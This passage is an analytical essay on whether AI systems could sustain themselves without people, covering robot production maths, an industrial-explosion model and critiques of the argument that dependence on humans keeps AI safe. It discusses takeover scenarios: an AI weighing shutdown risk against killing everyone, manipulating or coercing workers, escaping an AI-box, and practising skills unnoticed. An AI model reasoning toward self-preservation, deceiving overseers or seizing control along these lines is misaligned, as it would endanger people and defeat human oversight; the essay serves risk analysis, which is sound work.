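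The next two or three years should provide some evidence on the robot route. Cotra would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would move his earlier if the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even if they weren't very good, or if they became cheap and easy to repair sooner than he expects.

### Counting the robots

Once a good humanoid prototype exists, Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Suppose that factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. The total after n years is

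10,000 × (2^n − 1)

which comes to 82 million after 13 years and passes 100 million early in the fourteenth. A billion takes a little over three years more. So Lee's estimate roughly matches yearly doubling. He just doesn't think the first year has arrived, because no existing humanoid is good enough to count.

Robots also wear out. If output grows by a factor g each year and a share w of the existing robots wears out each year, the number still working after n years is

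10,000 × (g^n − (1 − w)^n) / (g − 1 + w)

The table gives the time needed to reach 100 million working robots.

| Output doubles every | No robots wear out | 20% wear out each year | Half wear out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.4 years | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 year | 13.3 years | 13.6 years | 13.9 years |
| 2 years | 24.0 years | 25.2 years | 26.3 years |
| 3 years | 34.0 years | 36.5 years | 38.7 years |

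The doubling time matters far more than the wear. While output is growing quickly, most robots are new, so losing half of the old ones each year delays the fleet's growth by only a few months. But once output stops growing, the fleet can't be larger than yearly output divided by w, the fraction of robots that wear out each year. If half wear out each year, keeping 100 million at work takes 50 million new ones every year. With no people left, the robots would have to make all of those themselves.

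With yearly doubling, factories would make only about 10 million robots in ten years. To reach 100 million in that time, they would have to double output every eight or nine months. But Cotra says that sustaining an AI civilisation of reasonable size would take millions of bodies, so 10 million might be enough. She doesn't require them all to be humanoids, since factory arms and driverless trucks would do much of the work. Lee's and Cotra's forecasts differ partly because Lee expects the AI systems to need ten to a hundred times as many robots as Cotra does.

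Few industries have doubled their output every year for long. The world installed roughly 25 times as much solar power in 2023 as in 2010, doubling about every three years. American factories grew faster in wartime, raising production of military aircraft from about 2,000 in 1939 to about 86,000 in 1943, which meant doubling every nine months. But the government was buying everything they could make, and growth slowed sharply the next year. Thirteen yearly doublings in a row would therefore be extraordinary, even with demand as strong as Cotra expects.

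### One chip, one solar panel and one robot

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems might get by with almost nothing on the day people disappear, rather than the large fleet assumed so far. In his thought experiment, everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip powered by a solar panel. The AI can remotely operate one robot, or two in another version. With each chip and solar panel the robot salvages, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robot can also build more robots from old car parts or other scrap, and each one can help build the next.

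One critic objected that power stations would fail within weeks, but dropped the objection after realising that Byrnes's AI didn't use the grid. He then agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

A harder objection to answer is that a robot made from scrap is likely to be clumsier and less reliable than the one that built it, and the original wears out as it works. Suppose the first robot builds four others before it breaks, and robots in each later generation build 20% fewer than their predecessors did. The number of robots in each generation rises to about 150 in the seventh, then falls to zero by the fourteenth. The robots would have to learn to make good new parts before the decline began.

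Byrnes thinks the AI systems would have a long time to learn. Manufacturers design rooftop solar panels to last 25 to 30 years, and he expects many to keep working long after that. He agrees that new chips would be much harder to make than new panels. But people organise chip production for low cost at an enormous scale, and a small population of AI systems would need neither. It could draw circuits with an electron beam, which is far slower than ASML's method but, he thinks, much simpler. That would remove one very difficult machine from the supply chain. The AI systems would still need pure silicon, clean gases and good vacuum pumps, each with its own supply chain.

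The outcome also depends on how much computing power a robot needs. If each robot needed ten thousand large chips, the AI systems would soon run out of chips to salvage. If the computer from a self-driving car is enough, as one participant in the discussion suggested, they could find plenty of these computers.

Byrnes's example shows that there is no fixed minimum number of robots. A very capable AI with a world full of salvage might need far fewer than the 100 million in Lee's estimate, and a less capable one might fail even with a billion. Byrnes didn't claim that this scenario is realistic, and nothing like it could work with today's robots, which usually have people nearby to repair them.

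### A century, according to ChatGPT

Yamakawa gave a much longer estimate in 2023. He listed 21 obstacles to AI surviving in the physical world, including repairs, spare parts, securing energy and building complete copies of its own hardware. He concluded that an AI without human help could take more than 100 years to overcome the hardware obstacles. But the difficulty estimates came from ChatGPT, whose knowledge ended in September 2021.

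In a follow-up the next year, he compared five sets of chatbot ratings, including the original one. The chatbots rated each obstacle for an AI with people on hand, with remote help, alone on Earth and alone in space, on a scale from 1 (developers could solve it within months or a few years) to 5 (it might take more than a century). In four of the five sets, the ratings rose as human help decreased. The fifth set had the opposite order, with the highest ratings when people were on hand and the lowest in space.

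The fourth and fifth sets both came from Google's Gemini. Yamakawa suggests reasons why space might be easier, such as plentiful sunlight and a stable environment, but Gemini may have mixed up the columns. He warns readers not to trust the estimates much, but adds that human forecasts aren't always better founded. His list usefully shows how many jobs there are, but the hundred-year figure shouldn't count as support for Lee.

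### An industrial explosion

Economic data are a better basis for estimating how fast machines could multiply. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more robot factories and physical production grows faster and faster. They expected it to begin with AI systems directing human workers.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced its workers. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the buildings and equipment it owns. He treats the robots and chips as two more products that the economy has to make. He then applies a method devised by von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand using only its own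 products. He finds that it could double roughly every year with the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions.

Growth is much slower today because a new factory is useless without workers, who can't be manufactured. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could put nearly all of its output into expansion. Binder finds that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half.

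Construction takes time, which slows growth further. In a very simple model with a single kind of equipment, the growth rate g satisfies

g = p e^(−gL) − w

where p is the amount of new equipment that each unit of equipment produces in a year, L is the delay before new equipment starts work, and w is the share that wears out each year. If p is 0.79, w is 0.10 and there is no delay, g is 0.69 and the economy doubles in a year. A delay of one year reduces g to 0.42, and doubling then takes about 20 months. Binder's full calculation, with realistic delays for different kinds of construction, also gives a doubling time of well under two years.

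The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. If that means growing from 10,000 robots a year to 20 million in four years, output would have to double every four or five months, about twice as fast as American aircraft production grew in the war.

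He has two reasons to think this is possible. The first is that humanoid robots use much the same kinds of parts as cars, and the car industry already makes around 90 million vehicles a year. The second is that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. That calculation leaves out repairs, electricity, computing and the person who helps when the robot gets stuck, so it is far too favourable for the robots of 2026.

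Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. But Trammell and Korinek (2023), who study full automation directly in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections to such growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence isn't justified, partly because there may be physical bottlenecks and it is unclear how quickly automation could happen.

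Countries might also choose to hold back, though Binder argued in an interview with Forethought that competition would make restraint unstable.

Binder's result depends on AI that can do any job a person can, and he says current systems aren't close. He doesn't forecast when such AI will arrive. His analysis is mostly about what happens afterwards, and there it supports Cotra. If AI did become that capable, the robots might follow within several years rather than the 10 to 20 Lee allows.

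But an economy could grow explosively and still need people. Binder points out that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. This is a good answer to the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent rapid growth. It doesn't show that AI systems could survive without people, because nobody would be left to do the remaining task.

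### How many people does AI need now?

Cotra would therefore like to track how many people AI systems need over time. She guesses that they need tens of millions today. Lee didn't dispute that guess, but nobody has counted.

It would be hard to decide whom to include. The people who build chips, data centres and power stations also need food, housing and medical care, which other people provide. If N people work directly for the AI supply chain, and supporting any one worker takes a share c of another worker's time, the total is

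N / (1 − c)

If we invent figures of 10 million direct workers and 0.6 for c, the total is 25 million. But many of the people who now do this work could stop without any AI system shutting down, because they design next year's chips or sell subscriptions. A count of everyone involved would therefore be much larger than the number the AI systems need.

The number of people needed also depends on how many AI systems there are. Companies are building more data centres, so the total number of people involved has probably risen recently, even if each copy of a model needs fewer. To find out whether AI is becoming more independent, researchers would have to estimate every year the smallest workforce that could sustain a fixed number of AI systems.

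Cotra wants to know how many people AI systems would need because she studies whether such systems could take over the world. Systems that need tens of millions of people need the cooperation of whole societies. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group they had coerced or won over might be enough. She thinks milestones like these will probably matter more to policymakers than complete self-sufficiency.

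The number would have to halve about every eight months to fall from 30 million to 1,000 within ten years. Lee doubts that even a mostly automated civilisation could manage with only thousands of workers, because the remaining jobs would be too widely scattered. He expects AI systems to be able to run a society of willing human workers a decade or more before robots can replace those workers.

Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, a few people still do odd jobs along the supply chain, and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without them. It may be impossible to test this. A company can send everyone home from one factory for a month and see what breaks, but nobody can do that with every mine, power station and chip factory at once.

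## Does needing people make AI systems safe?

If nobody can test whether AI systems could manage without people, an AI system could hardly be sure of it either. Some researchers find this reassuring, because an AI that killed everyone might soon stop working too. *Wanted*, an online appeal for examples of this idea, cites the English writer Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce.

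### The argument from dependence

Richards and colleagues give the fullest version in their 2023 article. They were answering a public statement, signed by leading AI researchers, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. For the sake of argument, they suppose that a superintelligent AI, better than people at almost any mental task, will one day exist. They then reason roughly as follows:

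1. AI systems can't keep themselves going without people.
2. A superintelligent AI would know this.
3. It would therefore try to preserve humanity, since people are as necessary to it as oxygen-producing plants are to people.
4. It could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from the mines to the data centres.
5. Getting there would take a long time, and each major step would be a visible checkpoint.
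6. People could intervene at any checkpoint.
7. So a rogue AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and people would have warning if the danger grew.

They conclude that extinction doesn't deserve the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war, though they don't say that it is impossible or that research on it should stop.

Step 1 is true today. Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2 alone, because an AI that knows it needs people will protect them only if it wants to keep running. Even then, it has a reason to preserve only the people it needs. If it needed 30 million people, which fits Cotra's guess of tens of millions, that would be less than 0.4% of the world's population.

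### Would an AI bet on skills it had never tried?

AI Impacts makes a narrower argument that states the missing assumption. It responds to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". An AI with long-term goals has to last long enough to achieve them. If it killed everyone before it had ever run a power grid or a chip factory, it would be risking those goals on skills it had never tested. It could practise first, but people would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips than an AI lying about its intentions.

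One commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an online discussion of this argument, replies that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already be able to support itself. That doesn't follow, because an AI could know how to release a deadly virus without knowing how to restart a power station.

A better reply is that waiting is also a gamble. Suppose that an AI expects to become self-sufficient in n years, and that in each year there is a chance r that people will shut it down or replace it. If it kills everyone now, it has a chance p of surviving. An AI that cares only about lasting would do better to act now if

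p > (1 − r)^n

If n is ten years and r is 2%, waiting succeeds 82% of the time, so an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of managing alone would wait. If r is 10%, waiting succeeds only 35% of the time, and the same AI would act. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that dependence on people deters an AI much more when the AI expects them to leave it running.

The AI's own estimate of p matters here, and it could be badly wrong. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost its ring of stones. An AI with a similar blind spot about power grids might be certain that it could run one, and discover its mistake only after everyone was dead.

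AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. That is a fair point about deliberate plans to gain power. But Russell's coffee robot cares about its own existence only until it has delivered the coffee, so if the power lasts that long, the robot has no reason to care about a power failure next week.

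An AI could also do great harm without thinking ahead. Another commenter in the same discussion compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, an agent whose user told it in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor plays an evil AI and does enough damage to ruin the economy. When it later needs a repair, it tries to call a technician, but nobody answers and the phones don't work. The original ChaosGPT did no such damage. Still, an AI like the imagined successor would need less ability than one that could take over the world and keep it running, so it could arrive earlier.

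### Hiring, persuading and forcing people

An AI that needs people's work doesn't have to leave them in charge. The easiest way to get the work is to pay for it, as the agent Luna did when it hired staff for its shop in San Francisco. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* points out that huge numbers of people already work on building server farms, chip factories and power supplies for AI, and nobody has to force them.

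Even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first and might have to manipulate them, according to The Spectator. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran an experiment in which a person played an AI locked in a box and had two hours of text chat to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. At least two gatekeepers did. This is weak evidence that a real AI could persuade people to release it, because the gatekeepers knew that no real AI would escape.

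AI Impacts objects that the AI would have to win over all the people with the relevant skills around the world, and that this is much harder than persuading a small, chosen group. That would be true if they all had to agree with the AI's aims, but a technician who repairs a cooling pump does it for wages and may not know whose computers it cools. Richards and colleagues propose dealing with manipulation as companies deal with phishing, through training and protective software. That could help people spot lies, but the AI doesn't need to lie to get the pump repaired.

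Using force becomes more practical as AI systems need fewer workers. Lee thinks, or at least hopes, that people would refuse to take orders from an AI through earpieces. Refusal would matter only if enough people refused together, because the AI could replace a few unskilled workers who walked out. Specialists are harder to replace, but companies also gain the most from automating what specialists know.

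Some people expect a compromise instead. In an online discussion of Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant finds this plausible because many social scientists think war usually costs both sides more than a deal. Dependence should help people here, because it makes a breakdown expensive for the AI. In a standard model of bargaining, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what they gain by cooperating. If cooperation produces S, and without a deal the AI would have a and people would have h, then people get

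h + (S − a − h)/2

Suppose that S is 100 and h is 20. If the AI can produce nothing alone, people get 60. If it learns to produce 60 alone, they get 30, although it still needs them to produce the other 40. If it can produce 80 alone, they get only the 20 they would have had anyway. People's bargaining power therefore shrinks long before the AI can do without them. The model also assumes that both sides keep their promises, which is doubtful for an AI that is planning to replace its partners.

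*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people would not be useful to a superintelligence for long. Its example is chess, where a person working with an engine plays better than the person alone but worse than the engine alone. Nakamura's 2014 loss to Stockfish, despite help from an older engine, fits this. People can no longer help Stockfish choose moves, but it still can't restart the computer it runs on. The website is probably right about any job that AI does better than people in every respect, but it gives no reason to think that AI will soon reach that point in repairing power lines.

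### Plants, chickens and horses

People depend on plants, yet they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age, partly because the damage takes so long to reach them. The air holds so much oxygen that if every plant died, people would starve long before they had trouble breathing. An AI with a large store of spare chips could likewise treat chip workers badly for years before it ran short.

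Farm animals are a more worrying comparison. People need chickens for food, so they keep billions of them, but they kill most meat chickens at about six weeks old. A critic makes this objection to the argument from dependence in *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, an online debate about whether AI and people are symbiotic. If AI systems kept people alive as slaves or livestock, humanity would survive, but that outcome would still be a catastrophe.

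The same critic points out that AI may not always need what supports it now. Such dependence can end within decades, as it did with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, when farms and cities depended on them. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work, about 3 million were left. Their numbers fell because owners stopped breeding replacements, not because anyone set out to get rid of them.

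The comparison with animals has limits, because workers, unlike chickens, can strike, negotiate or do their jobs badly on purpose. Work in a chip factory depends much more on goodwill than laying eggs does, so an AI that needed skilled people would have some reason to treat them decently. It would have less reason if it had all the knowledge and needed people only for manual work.

Another biological example from Richards and colleagues does little to help their case. To show that a species can wipe out others without being intelligent, they describe the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian, over 350 million years ago. The plants changed the atmosphere and are thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. They had no goals, so an argument about what a clever AI would choose to do can't rule out this kind of harm.

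### Who would stop at a checkpoint?

Philosophers have examined the second half of the argument more formally. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from Richards and colleagues' article and similar remarks by others. They list five checkpoints:

- whether to build a superintelligent AI
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
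- whether to automate the economy fully
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat

They conclude from these that humans can prevent an AI catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way. One can accept that and still be worried, because people might not make those decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints would come too late, because a superintelligence would already exist. It could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would badly disrupt society. People would then depend on the AI as well, which would make them slower to turn it off.

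Much of this follows from their definition, since they assume an AI far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion. Their examples also don't show that such an AI could do without people. Money from financial markets is useful because it pays for things people make. That money would let the AI escape any particular owner's control, but the AI would still need workers.

They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they finish it, and then to agree not to. New abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, and leading researchers disagree enormously about the danger. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, not one leading AI company joined. (Uuk works for the institute, but the companies' refusal isn't in dispute.)

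Companies have since shown that they will sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when Astra showed signs of critical hacking abilities. But while OpenAI can test a model's hacking skills, no company has a test for how close the whole economy is to running without people, so none could tell when to stop automating.

Each step will also look like an ordinary business decision. For example, a chip company that is short of trained workers could expand by automating their jobs. A company can depend on workers and still want to replace them. Uber needed its drivers while it spent years trying to develop self-driving cars.

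This also weakens AI Impacts' point that people would notice an AI practising the skills it needed to survive, because the people who noticed might be paying for the practice. AI Impacts calls it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to prove that it can rebuild itself from scratch. But asking it to run one factory for a month sounds harmless, and people don't treat FANUC's unattended robots as a warning. A long enough series of such requests could give an AI most of the practice it needed.

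### Harm from AI that still needs people

Cotra thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct. That is right if they do it deliberately and intend to outlast humanity. AI systems could cause other disasters without being able to survive on their own, or even having goals.

Richards and colleagues themselves warn that AI could accidentally kill millions, for example if governments connected it to nuclear weapons. They think a flawed, not very intelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. If a computer had been authorised to retaliate by itself, its need for electricity and repairs would not have prevented a war.

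Deliberate misuse is possible for the same reason, since people who want to use an AI system as a weapon will keep its computers running. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find new medicines and used it to look for poisons instead. It produced thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

AI systems could also take control and leave most people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, "takeover" means that AI systems which badly defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. The notes put the chance that humanity then goes extinct at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the overall expected share of deaths is

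0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive. The notes describe themselves as low-effort and very speculative. They also point out that the survivors would have lost control of their future.

Redwood Research mentions that AI systems might spare people to keep human allies during a transition, but this hardly affects the estimate. After that, people's survival depends mainly on whether the AI systems care about it at all. Keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very weak preference might be enough. The notes put the chance of at least a weak motive to keep people alive at about 85%, counting both the systems' own preferences and possible rewards from others. A commenter who found the reasoning sensible put the chance at no more than 10–15%.
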